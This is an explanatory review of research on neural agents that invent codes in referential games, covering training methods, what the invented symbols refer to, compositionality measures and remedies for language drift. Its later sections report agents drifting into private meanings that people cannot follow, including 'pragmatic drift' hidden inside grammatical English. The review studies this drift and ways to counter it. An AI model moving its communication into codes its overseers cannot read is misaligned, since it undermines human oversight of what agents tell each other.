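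A speaker that sent such blends could encode much more information in the exact proportions than a symbol can carry. When Havrylov and Titov trained players on blends and tested them with real symbols, the success rate dropped by up to 20%, so they used a "straight-through" version. In this version, the speaker sends plain B, but the software calculates the slopes as if it had sent the blend. The speaker's training then also reflects how the listener would have responded to a little more of A. The slopes are approximate, but after 400 updates they pointed in a broadly correct direction more than 99% of the time.

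One pair trained this way won 95.7% of games, against a chance level of 0.8%. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates and produced less successful codes, except when messages had only one symbol. Surprisingly, straight-through training was also faster when longer messages were allowed, even though there were more messages to choose from. The players hardly needed the extra symbols for capacity, since they could in principle win 99.4% of such games with a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10,000 if they used all symbols equally often. They used some of the extra room for redundancy, with several messages for the same content.

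Gumbel-softmax trains the speaker faster than REINFORCE, but it is a less realistic model of how people develop a language. With REINFORCE, the speaker learns only from the outcome of the game, while with Gumbel-softmax it learns from gradients calculated through the listener's weights, information that no human speaker has about a partner. The extra information is an advantage for Havrylov and Titov's goal of training the networks effectively.

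### Letting the listener reply

All of these messages went one way. *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* (Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues, 2017) let both players send messages for up to ten rounds, and the listener decided when to stop and guess. In most of the tests, each message was a string of up to 32 ones and zeros. The speaker saw a photograph of a mammal, while the listener saw only short written descriptions of all the candidate animals, so the players could not win by comparing pixels. The listener did not start entirely without language, because its word vectors came from a system trained on text.

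With 60 familiar mammals, the listener ranked the right description first in 86% of games (chance 1.7%) and among its top six in 96.6% (chance 10%). When the target was one of ten mammals that the pair had never encountered, the right description was among the top seven of 70 in up to 45% of games (chance 10%). Longer messages helped with the unfamiliar mammals but made little difference with familiar ones. For unfamiliar insects the figure was only 17%, or 27% when the listener could focus on particular words in the descriptions.

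The exchanges were longer for animals that were harder for a separate image classifier to recognise (the correlation between classifier score and exchange length was −0.81). Limited message capacity does not explain the longer exchanges, since a single 32-bit message can distinguish far more than 60 animals. On familiar animals, the listener tended to stop once its guess had settled, much as people continue a conversation until they have enough evidence of understanding.

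Evtimova and colleagues describe the listener's messages as increasingly specific questions because they became more predictable during an exchange, while the speaker's became less predictable. This pattern would fit questions and answers, but it doesn't show that any message worked as a question.

### More candidates and more players

Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, thought most of these games were so easy that they couldn't distinguish good codes from bad ones. They trained players on up to 1.4 million photographs, with as many as 1,024 candidates and populations of up to 50 speakers and 50 listeners. The speaker saw only the target and sent ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20. The speaker learned by a form of REINFORCE, and the listener by ordinary backpropagation.

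Training became less stable as the number of candidates grew. Average training accuracy was 98.9% with 20 candidates but 76.0% with 1,024, and it varied widely between runs. Chaabouni and colleagues added a penalty that kept the speaker's policy close to a slowly moving average of its earlier versions, so that the code could not change too abruptly for the listener to follow. Accuracy with 1,024 candidates then rose to 98.3%.

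They also showed that pairs can score almost the same on an easy test but differ on a harder one. Pairs trained with 64, 256 or 1,024 candidates all won more than 99.7% of new games with 16 candidates, where chance is 6.3%. With 1,024 candidates, where chance is 0.1%, the same pairs won 87.4%, 93.3% and 96.1%, respectively.

Even the harder test missed large differences. When pairs trained on general photographs played with portraits of celebrities, their average score fell from 96% to 37%, with 1,024 candidates in both cases. Two pairs whose scores differed by only 0.23 percentage points on the general photographs won 28% and 68% of games on the portraits. As with "bozopite" in the Talking Heads experiment, success on familiar scenes did not show how the code would apply to new ones.

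Studies of people suggest that larger communities develop more systematic languages, so Chaabouni and colleagues expected larger populations to help. They paired speakers and listeners at random during training and compared the results with those of separate pairs. All the games in this table had 1,024 candidates.

| Training | Won on celebrity portraits | Won on general photographs |
|---|---|---|
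| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| One pair, best of ten runs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| 10 pairs mixed | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| 50 pairs mixed | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 50 pairs mixed, with speakers imitating the most successful one | 92.8% | 96.7% |

Increasing population size alone gave no consistent advantage. Training ten separate pairs and keeping the best worked about as well as mixing players across pairs, and imitation helped more than adding players. In *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) reproduced this mismatch with the human findings and questioned whether simulated populations should consist of identical learners.

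### What is still in use

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 kept the roles and the shared payoff, and they still gave players image vectors from a pretrained network. Some of the newer image networks learn without human labels, which removes one source of ready-made categories. Both training methods also remain in use. *CtD* (2026) uses Havrylov and Titov's method as a baseline, and *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) tests its players on the same image collections as Chaabouni and colleagues, with up to 4,096 candidates.

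Neither REINFORCE nor straight-through Gumbel-softmax has proved better in general. Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, compared them in games with 100 candidates, after training agents with messages of at most four symbols from a vocabulary of ten. On varied photographs, agents trained with REINFORCE won 85.8% of games and those trained with Gumbel-softmax won 73.5%, compared with 1% by chance. When all the candidates belonged to the same class, the REINFORCE agents won 30.9% and the Gumbel-softmax agents 35.4%.

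The number of candidates matters just as much here. In *EmCom-Diffusion*, Omoto and Taniguchi (2026) trained a pair of networks with straight-through Gumbel-softmax. With the same messages and listener, accuracy fell from 98.8% among 32 random candidates (chance 3.1%) to 49.8% among 5,000 (chance 0.02%).

After the 2022 results on populations, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, returned to single-symbol messages from a vocabulary of 100 and a speaker trained by REINFORCE, but had every agent both speak and listen. Populations of 1,000 agents won 95.9% of two-candidate games, and two agents describing the same scene chose the same symbol about 92% of the time.

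They also compared this design with the older one, in which some agents only speak and others only listen. They trained ten agents of each kind on portraits, with ten candidates, until both groups won 95% of games. Agents that played both roles chose the same symbol 74% of the time, while the fixed speakers did so only 16% of the time. The listeners in the second group had learned a separate code for each speaker. A population can therefore win nearly every game without a common language. This may be partly why Chaabouni and colleagues' populations, which also had fixed roles, gained little from size. By contrast, *Drawing with Strangers* (2026), in which agents communicate by sketches, finds that agents from larger groups are much better understood by agents from groups they have never met.

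The players have changed most. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) keeps the payoff of 1 or 0, but improves the language models' written instructions instead of changing their weights. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), two copies of GPT-5.4 mini invent a code for objects described by familiar features. The players in both papers already have a language and its concepts, so they only have to agree which signal stands for which concept. The networks of 2016 also had to settle what their symbols would distinguish.

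## What do the invented messages refer to?

A symbol that helps a listener pick out a photograph of a dog need not mean "dog". In the simplest games, the invented symbols often did not stand for any kind of object, even though the players won. Researchers learned this by looking inside the networks, giving them strange inputs and changing the rules. Some of the rule changes brought the messages closer to categories that people would recognise.

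### How two symbols can separate hundreds of objects

Some of the 2016 speakers used only two symbols for 463 kinds of object, yet won 99% of two-candidate games. If the symbols had simply named two classes, such as living things and everything else, the speakers would have won only about 75%, because the listener has to guess whenever both pictures fall in the same class.

A speaker that sees both pictures can do better by comparing them. For example, it can use A for "the redder one" and B for "the less red one". A brown dog then gets A when paired with a lettuce and B when paired with a tomato. The listener makes the same comparison and picks the right picture unless the two are equally red. Neither symbol refers to dogs, tomatoes or even red things, since a barely red picture gets A whenever the other is less red.

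An experimenter can tell such a code from a set of names by showing the speaker the same two pictures with the target switched. The symbol always changes if it expresses a comparison, but changes for only about half the pairs if the code consists of two names.

### Winning with noise

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt the 2016 networks, using the speaker design with a built-in comparison and a vocabulary of 100 symbols. They first examined how the players represented the images. Each player turns an image's input vector into its own vector. For every pair of test images, they measured how similar the two images' vectors were in the input, in the speaker and in the listener. They then correlated these three lists of similarities. A correlation of 1 means that two lists rank the pairs in the same order.

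When both players saw the same photographs, 96 of 100 training runs succeeded. In those, the speaker's and listener's lists correlated with each other at 0.98, but each correlated with the input at only 0.33. In the four failed runs, the lists correlated less with each other (0.39) and more with the input (0.58 and 0.42). Learning to communicate had made the players' lists more similar to each other and less similar to the input.

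This does not seem to be because the players merged all dogs, which would be harmless since the game never requires them to tell one dog from another. Merging would have made photographs of the same kind of thing more alike inside the speaker, but their similarity fell from 1.94 to 0.57 on a scale where the average pair scores 0. The similarity between two avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while that between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

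Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. The best pair trained on identical photographs won 95% of these games, against a chance level of 50%. The best pair trained on different photographs of the same kinds of thing won 87%, more than the 83% it scored on the game it had trained for. Training on different photographs was supposed to encourage symbols for kinds of object, but only 19 of its 100 runs succeeded.

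Bouchacourt and Baroni also swapped the target in 1,000 pairs of noise inputs, and the speaker's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of them. On its own, this is weak evidence that the speaker compares the two inputs, because a speaker that named only the target, using 100 equally common names, would also change its symbol 99% of the time. But they saw the same patterns with vocabularies as small as two symbols, where such naming could not produce them.

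The noise result shows that these players could win without any object to refer to. It does not prove that their symbols were unrelated to objects when they saw photographs. In 2016 the symbols had matched human categories more often than chance. However, players who only compared the images, for instance by colour, could also produce such a match if fruit tends to be redder than furniture.

### When the speaker sees only the target

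If the speaker cannot see the distractors, it has nothing to compare the target with. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that it can still send a hash code instead of describing the object. A hash code is a string computed from low-level details of the image and used to identify it.

In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues trained speakers of this kind in two studies. In the first, the players received lists of attributes that people had assigned to everyday concepts, such as "has a tail" or "is black". With five candidates, chance was 20%. Speakers limited to two symbols per message used only 31 messages for 363 concepts and still won 92.0% of their training games. A distractor rarely shares the target's message, so players with 31 equally common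 messages could win up to about 94% of games. They therefore had little to gain from separating the concepts further. With up to ten symbols per message, they used 355 messages and won 98.5%.

When the distractors were chosen at random, concepts that shared a message tended to have attributes in common. They resembled each other less when the distractors were things that occur together in real life, such as sheep and goats, because the players then had to tell similar things apart.

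The pairs with ten-symbol messages also won 81.6% of games about concepts they had not trained on. Nearly all of the speaker's messages in those games were new to the listener, which suggests the messages had reusable parts. On invented objects with random combinations of attributes, the score fell to 42.6%.

### Topographic similarity

In a compositional language, the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined, as in "red circle". The usual proxy is topographic similarity, which measures whether similar objects get similar messages:

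$$\text{topographic similarity} = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(d(x_i, x_j),\; d(m_i, m_j)\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is an object, $m_i$ is its message, and the correlation runs over all pairs of objects. The distance between two messages is usually the number of symbols one must insert, delete or replace to turn the first into the second. The correlation is usually between ranks, so only the order of the distances matters.

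Two languages can assign the same four messages to four objects differently. In language 1, a red circle is AX, a red square is AY, a blue circle is BX and a blue square is BY. Language 2 swaps the last two messages, so a blue circle is BY and a blue square is BX.

| Pair of objects | Properties that differ | Letters that differ, language 1 | Letters that differ, language 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
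| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Language 1 scores 1 and language 2 scores −0.5, although a listener can win every game with either. In language 2 the first letter still gives the colour, but X means "circle" after A and "square" after B. With only four objects, a perfect score can easily be luck, since 8 of the 24 ways to assign the four messages to them score 1.

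Other measures give the same code different scores. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) introduced positional disentanglement in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*. It measures whether each position in a message carries information about only one property. Language 2 scores 0.5, because one of its two positions does. They also proposed an order-free version, which measures whether each symbol has one meaning wherever it occurs. A miniature language they built by hand scored a perfect 1 on the order-free measure, 0.43 on positional disentanglement and 0.75 on topographic similarity. *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games* (Dagan, Hupkes and Bruni, 2020) calculates topographic similarity with a different distance between messages and a different correlation, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others.

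In the attribute games of Lazaridou and colleagues, topographic similarity rose from 0.13 with two-symbol messages to 0.26 with ten-symbol messages. About a third of the mammals had messages beginning with the same two symbols. However, untrained networks also produced somewhat similar messages for similar objects, because a network tends to respond to similar inputs in similar ways. A positive score therefore does not prove that the players developed the structure by communicating.

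### From attributes to pixels

In their second study, Lazaridou and colleagues gave the players raw pixels, so the networks had to learn to process images while they learned to communicate. Each image showed one coloured shape on a floor.

| Game | Chance | Won on new images | Messages used | Topographic similarity | What the messages mainly described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 candidates | 5% | 93.6% | 1,068 | 0.13 | Position |
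| 2 candidates | 50% | 93.4% | 13 | 0.006 | Nothing clear |
| 2 candidates, target in a different place for each player | 50% | 85.7% | 8 | 0.07 | Colour |
| Same, with five equally common colours and shapes | 50% | 89.9% | 5 | 0.06 | Colour |

The first two games have almost the same score but quite different codes. In the last game, the five messages corresponded exactly to the five colours. If a speaker names only the colour, the listener has to guess in the one round out of five where both objects have the same colour, so the pair should win 90% of rounds, which is almost exactly what happened. Mentioning the shape as well would have won most of the remaining rounds, but the players never learned to do it.

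Lazaridou and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read properties of the scene from the speaker's internal vectors. In the last game, the classifiers recovered the object's position 89.4% of the time, against 20% by chance, although the messages were about colour. A speaker's internal vectors can hold information that never reaches the listener. The same caution applies to Bouchacourt and Baroni's comparison of internal representations, so their tests of behaviour matter more.

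Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that structured messages are most likely when the players already perceive the world as structured. But *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning From Raw Visual Input* (Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas, 2018) obtained a language with compositional properties from pixels alone, with each speaker choosing the message that it would itself understand best.

### How much restriction does a compositional code need?

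Giving objects separate attributes is not enough to produce a compositional code either. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, used 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four line styles. An answerer sees the object, while a questioner knows only which two properties it has to report, such as colour and shape. Each sends one symbol in each of two rounds, and then the questioner reports the two values. Guessing would get both right 6% of the time.

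| Questioner's vocabulary | Answerer's vocabulary | Answerer remembers the first round | Both values right, training objects | Both values right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols, which helped little with new objects. With 12 symbols, enough to name every colour, shape and style, the answerer used the same symbol for different things in different rounds. Kottur and colleagues then cut its vocabulary to four and erased its memory, so that it could not tell the rounds apart. The questioner then always used one particular symbol to ask for the colour, and the reply "1" to that symbol always meant blue. The test set had only about 13 new objects, but the differences are large.

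The later study by Chaabouni and colleagues suggests that 64 objects may have been too few. In their game, the listener had to reconstruct every property of an object from the message, and the test objects were new combinations of familiar values. With two properties of ten values each, pairs of players got none of the new combinations right. With a hundred values each, many pairs got more than 98% right without any special restrictions. Accuracy also depended on the share of each value's possible combinations that the players had met. When Chaabouni and colleagues kept the number of objects at 10,000 but raised the number of values per property from 100 to 200, accuracy on new combinations fell from 92.7% to 22.8%.

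The codes that handled new combinations well were not reliably more compositional. Chaabouni and colleagues looked for a correlation in 141 settings and found a significant one in only four, about as many as one would expect by chance. With about ten runs per setting, though, they could have detected only a strong correlation. More convincingly, codes in one setting with more than 98% accuracy on new combinations had positional disentanglement scores ranging from 0.02 to 0.72.

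One successful code used three-symbol messages to describe two properties. The third symbol alone identified the first property 89% of the time, and the second symbol alone identified the other property 68% of the time. The first symbol carried a little information about both properties and resolved the remaining cases.

Compositional codes did have advantages. Of the codes with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90% were more than 80% accurate on new combinations. Topographic similarity, the standard measure, was a much poorer guide here, since only 11% of the codes that scored above 0.5 on it were that accurate. New listeners also learned the more compositional codes faster. Dagan and colleagues regularly replaced some of the players with newcomers, so that codes had to be learnable. Their codes improved most when the newcomers' network designs could evolve too.

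### Long messages for common things

People tend to have short words for common things. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found that networks did the opposite. The speaker had to tell the listener which of 1,000 items it had been given, using at most 30 symbols. Some items were far more common than others. Successful pairs were more than 99% accurate, compared with 0.1% by chance, but nearly all their messages were close to the maximum length, and the most common items had the longest ones. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, messages averaged 29.4 symbols, while common English words average 3.7 letters.

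Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the listener. Untrained speakers showed no preference for long messages, but untrained listeners produced more distinct internal responses to the long messages of trained speakers than to shorter ones. Long messages were therefore easier to tell apart, and speakers had no reason to avoid them because the game's ordinary payoff rewards only accuracy. Human speakers also want to save effort. When the researchers added a penalty for each symbol, the average message length fell to 7.2 and common items got shorter messages. Too large a penalty stopped the players from learning to communicate.

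### Games that call for a category

A player can identify a single picture by an accidental detail, but ten pictures of red triangles are unlikely to share that detail. *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (Mu and Goodman, 2021) therefore has speakers describe sets. In the set-reference game, both players see the same ten targets and ten distractors. In the concept game, each player sees different examples of the same concept. The listener judges every picture separately, so chance accuracy is 50%. Harnad called this kind of absolute judgement identifying.

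The table gives their results with simple shapes. Agreement measures how closely messages and concepts correspond, corrected for chance, and has a maximum of 1.

| Training game | Accuracy on new concepts | Agreement | Accuracy when playing the concept game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 98% | 0.04 | 50% |
| Set, same pictures for both players | 87% | 0.59 | 90% |
| Set, different pictures | 75% | 0.66 | 82% |

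The players with the highest score in their own game had the least consistent messages, and they scored at chance when they had to communicate a concept. Their many messages for red triangles might have described something real, such as where each triangle was, but they did not convey "red triangle" in a way that worked for other pictures. A speaker trained on the concept game usually sent the same five symbols for any red triangle. The differences were in the same direction but smaller with photographs of birds.

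Even these codes were only partly compositional. One speaker's message for "green and triangle" used symbols from its message for "green" but none from its message for "triangle". Mu and Goodman trained another network to combine the messages for two simple concepts into a single message for both. On combinations absent from that network's training data, listeners were 70% accurate with its messages and 84% accurate with the speaker's own.

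*Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication* (Ohmer, Duda and Bruni, 2022) used a more direct method, telling the speaker which attributes mattered in each round. The players learned to communicate at different levels of detail, sometimes leaving out an irrelevant attribute and sometimes marking it as irrelevant.

Games that use sets or concepts need labelled images, but large photograph collections often lack labels. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, avoided the need for labels by altering each training photograph separately for the two players, with random cropping, colour changes and blurring. The speaker saw only the target and sent one of 2,048 symbols. The listener then chose among 128 photographs, so random guessing would be right 0.8% of the time. In the table, the match between symbols and object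 labels is scored from 0 to 1.

| Training photographs | Players' vision networks | Won with photographs | Won with noise | Match with object labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 84.7% | Not above chance |
| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 |

Altering the photographs lowered the players' success rate by about ten percentage points, but it stopped them from communicating about noise. Some of their symbols stood for recognisable categories that have no single English name, such as birds on branches or dogs indoors. One test is not enough, because a code can depend partly on objects and partly on unrelated details. The players in the first row won 43.4% of the noise games, yet their symbols were also clearly related to the object labels.

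### Turning messages back into pictures

A comparison with human labels misses anything that the labels leave out. A message that means "birds on branches" gets little credit if the only label is "bird". In 2026, Omoto and Taniguchi tried to avoid this problem with EmCom-Diffusion, which compares each message with its image. They trained a speaker and a listener on everyday photographs, with messages of eight symbols from a vocabulary of 256. Then they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to generate each photograph from the speaker's message. They tested it by generating pictures from the speaker's messages for 5,000 new photographs and measuring how similar each picture was to the original.

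Pictures generated from the invented messages scored 0.247 for similarity to the original photographs, as measured by DINOv2, an image network trained without language. Pictures generated from random symbols scored 0.022, and those generated from human captions scored 0.438. The captions had an advantage because Stable Diffusion, which generated the pictures, had already learned from English text. The messages clearly preserved some of the photographs' content in a form that a model outside the pair that invented them could learn to use.

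Omoto and Taniguchi also tested what other measures fail to detect. For each photograph, they chose one that looked similar and one that did not, then checked which of the two each measure matched to the original message. A random choice would pick the similar photograph 50% of the time.

- When both alternatives had messages that differed from the original's by the same number of symbols, topographic similarity had nothing to go on and scored 50%. EmCom-Diffusion scored 78–80%.
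- Concept matching, which pairs each symbol with one of 80 listed object categories, scored 68.8% when the messages differed by one symbol and 55.3% when they differed by three.
- Translating the messages into English worked slightly better than EmCom-Diffusion at first, at 73.6% against 70.8%. When the human captions of the two alternatives were almost equally similar to the original's, translation fell to 55.4% and EmCom-Diffusion to 63.3%.

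Omoto and Taniguchi chose these cases to expose known weaknesses of the older measures, so the results do not show that their measure is better in general. Stable Diffusion produces plausible pictures even from random symbols, so a score means little without the random baseline. The score also does not show whether a message preserved the objects, their arrangement or the texture of the scene. A code of comparisons such as "the redder one" would probably score badly even if it won many games, because such a message carries little information about a picture unless the other candidate is known.

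## How can agents that learn by playing be kept in human language?

People usually cannot understand the codes that networks invent. One alternative is to teach the players English first and then let them improve by playing. But the usual reward depends only on whether the listener picks the target, so players trained on it alone tend to lose English grammar and the ordinary meanings of words, which researchers call language drift.

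Suppose a speaker has learned English from captions, and it must describe a picture of a dog on a surfboard so that a listener can tell it from a picture of a bicycle. The speaker starts with "a dog on a surfboard". The listener would also choose correctly after hearing "dog surfboard", so leaving out the small words doesn't lower the reward. In a later game the speaker by chance samples "dog toaster", and the listener still picks the dog. REINFORCE then makes "toaster" more likely for similar pictures, and a listener that is also learning begins to connect the word with surfboards. Eventually the speaker can win with "toaster" alone, but only with this listener.

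As with Lewis's lanterns, the payoff does not determine which signal goes with which meaning, so English is only one of an enormous number of equally good codes. Players that learn English first start with that code, but the payoff gives them no reason to return to it if they drift away. This is true of models of any size, as long as both players learn and are rewarded only for success.

### Teaching the speaker names

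Lazaridou and colleagues tried a remedy alongside their original two-picture game. They gave each of the speaker's 100 symbols the name of a kind of object. The speaker played the game in about half of its training rounds and labelled a single photograph in the other half. Both tasks used the same layer of the network to process the image, so learning the names could affect the messages.

The pair still won essentially every game, compared with 50% by chance. The speaker used 88 symbols, and the purity of its symbol groups rose to 70%, which was 37 percentage points above chance. The best speaker without labels had reached 46%. In the 632 test games where the target had a taught name, the speaker sent exactly that name 47% of the time, while chance would give 1%. The pair won about half of these games with some other word, since any word the listener understood was enough to win.

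For a test with people, the researchers switched the game's images to regions cut out of photographs and kept the labelling task the same. They took 298 pairs of regions for which the trained listener had chosen correctly, replaced each symbol with its English name, and asked people which picture was more related to the word. People chose the target 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The speaker seldom had an accurate name to offer, because earlier human descriptions contained any of the 100 taught words for only 25 of the pairs.

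The speaker sent "dolphin" for a picture of the sea, and all ten people who saw that pair of pictures picked the sea. The speaker presumably had no label for the sea, but photographs of dolphins contain a lot of water, so the network probably represented the two kinds of picture similarly. People could connect the word to the picture because they know dolphins live in the sea. When the speaker sent "fence" for a patch of land, eight out of ten people chose correctly. The labels made the code more useful to people, but people only had to decide which of two pictures fitted better, and most would presumably reject "dolphin" as a name for an empty sea.

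### Starting from human conversations

Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, began with whole sentences. In their game, an answerer sees a photograph. A questioner starts with a one-sentence caption and asks ten questions to work out what the photograph looks like. After each answer, the questioner predicts the photograph's vector, and the reward is how much closer the prediction has moved to the true vector.

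Both players first learned to imitate human questions and answers about 68,000 photographs. The researchers then introduced the reward gradually, applying it first to only the tenth exchange, then to the last two, and so on until it covered the whole conversation. The true image vectors stayed fixed throughout, but by the end nothing in the training required the players to keep using English as humans do.

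The researchers showed people the resulting conversations with 16 photographs and asked for their five best guesses. The right photograph had an average rank of 3.70 when the players had only imitated people, and 2.73 after reward training. A random ordering of all 16 would average 8.5, but the comparison is rough because people gave only five guesses. Reward training also made the answers more informative. The answerer might say that something was probably black, though it was hard to tell, instead of replying that it couldn't see.

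People could evidently still use these conversations, but the test did not measure whether individual words had kept their usual meanings. A gradual switch to the reward can only delay drift, because the final reward is the same.

### Rewarding good English as well as success

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured drift directly by using translation instead of image guessing. The speaker translates a French caption into English, and the listener translates that English into German. The reward is the log-probability the listener assigns to the correct German translation. It doesn't directly measure the quality of the speaker's English, but the researchers could compare that English with a correct caption afterwards.

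They then added two scores to the speaker's reward. For an English message $m$, the full reward is

$$R = \log p_{\text{listener}}(\text{German} \mid m) + \beta_1 \log p_{\text{text}}(m) + \beta_2 \log p_{\text{image}}(\text{photograph} \mid m).$$

The second term comes from a language model and is higher when the message is more probable as English. The third comes from a model that ranks images by how well they fit a text, and is higher when the message identifies the caption's photograph. Both models stay fixed while the two translators learn.

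The table gives the results in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its short word sequences match those in a correct translation. The language model in the last two rows was trained on image captions.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before play | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the listener learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, reward for success only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
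| Success and image score | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Success and language-model score | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Success and both scores | 26.2 | 27.9 |

When the agents were rewarded only for success, the German improved but the English score fell by more than half. One speaker used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions that should have mentioned a child, although no training text used the word that way. The listener had learned the new meaning and could still produce the German for "child". The agents kept nouns better than function words such as "to", probably because the listener needed nouns more.

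The language-model score restored most of the grammar, but fluent sentences can still omit details. In one caption, a man's black jacket became "a jacket", and the colour returned only when the researchers added the image score. On its own, the image score did little to improve the English, partly because BLEU mostly measures wording. It helped more when the language model had learned from encyclopedia articles instead of captions, raising the English BLEU score from 21.6 to 23.7.

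### Passing the language on

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used the same translation game without adding a judge of the English. Their method repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the current players, called students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Let the teachers play for a limited time with success as the only reward.
3. Train the student speaker briefly to imitate the teacher's messages.
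4. Freeze the student speaker while the student listener adjusts to it.

Only the first students learn from human text. A student that briefly imitates its teacher is expected to pick up the teacher's regular habits, which are quick to learn, and miss the odd ones. In most cycles, a separate language model did assign a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

Ordinary play raised the German score by 11.3 BLEU points and lowered the English score by 10.2. With seeded iterated learning, German rose by 12.6 points and English did not fall. The method improved the fluency of the English but not its meaning, since an image-ranking model became no better at using the English to find the right photograph among 20.

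Lu and colleagues also tried mixing human translations into the training throughout, as the labelling remedy did with object names. This could keep the English up to 1.2 points closer to the correct captions than their own method did, but weighting the human text that heavily made the German worse. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) later combined the two approaches in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, after finding that the mixture can collapse late in training and that seeded iterated learning leaves a speaker that assigns lower probability to human-written text.

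When the researchers stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary play, the English deteriorated sharply while the German kept improving. The remedy therefore works only while it is running, as expected if the payoff never favours English.

### Choosing among ready-made captions

Both translation studies relied on automatic measures. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) tested several remedies on human listeners, using cartoon scenes of two children called Mike and Jenny. Each game had two candidate scenes, so chance accuracy was 50%.

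Their own remedy was to train the speaker's captioner on human captions and then freeze it. The captioner sees only the target and proposes 20 English captions. A separate component, which also sees the distractor, learns from the listener's guesses which caption to send. Play can therefore change only which caption the speaker chooses.

The table shows the results for similar pairs of scenes. The listener in the middle column had trained with that speaker.

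| Speaker | Won with its own listener | Won with people |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from the game only | 98% | 50% |
| Captioner that never plays | 77% | 78% |
| Captioner retrained on game rewards | 82% | 62% |
| Same, with a penalty for moving away from the original captioner | 79% | 69% |
| Captioning and the game learned together | 94% | 71% |
| Frozen captioner, learned choice, first version | 92% | 81% |
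| Frozen captioner, learned choice, second version | 83% | 86% |

Retraining the captioner made it less useful to people, even when it won more games with its own listener. Only the speakers that kept the captioner frozen improved on the original captioner. The second version chooses a caption by estimating how a listener would respond to each one. This works only if the captioner proposes at least one suitable sentence, which is less likely with a general language model only loosely connected to the image.

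Lazaridou and colleagues let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target, but this did not fully prevent drift from human usage. When the speaker could learn only how to choose a caption, human listeners won 92% of games and the trained listener won 88%. When the players' vision networks could also learn, the trained listener's score rose to 96% and the human listeners' score fell to 88%.

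In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess which picture was meant, but the trained listener chose correctly. The pair may have come to use the sentence for a yellow hat, or for a darker picture. The researchers call this pragmatic drift, in which the partners read something into a sentence that people would not. Because the sentence is still grammatical and true, neither a grammar check nor a comparison with the target image would detect the drift.

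Because a listener could not join in such an agreement if it could not learn, the researchers trained one on human captions, froze it, and used its guesses as the reward. Trained with this reward, the retrained captioner with a penalty won 75% of games with people, up from 69%, and the first version of the learned choice won 86%, up from 81%. The speaker that learned captioning and the game together did not benefit, winning 68% compared with 71%.

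### When the frozen listener differs from people

A frozen listener may still respond to things that people don't notice. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) tested an existing captioner with a retriever it had never trained with. A retriever is a network that finds the image best matching a text. In each game, it chose among ten images from the same video scene, many of them nearly identical.

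| Who guessed | With the captioner's sentences | With human sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 50.0% | 16.3% |
| People | 12.8% | 54.3% |

The researchers selected the games so that the retriever would win half of them, which means the 50% is not a finding. In the full set, it won 27.9% with the captioner's sentences and 17.4% with human ones. Still, the captioner's sentences helped the retriever even though they were almost useless to people. When only the two closest distractors remained, it won 48.7% of games, compared with 33.3% by chance, so it wasn't just ruling out the more distant frames.

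Nobody knows exactly which cues the retriever used. Both networks used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, so the sentences may have reflected details of how CLIP represents an image. Human writers had an advantage with human readers because they had seen the distractors. They often mentioned tiny differences, such as a backpack being barely visible, that a general-purpose retriever had not been trained to use.

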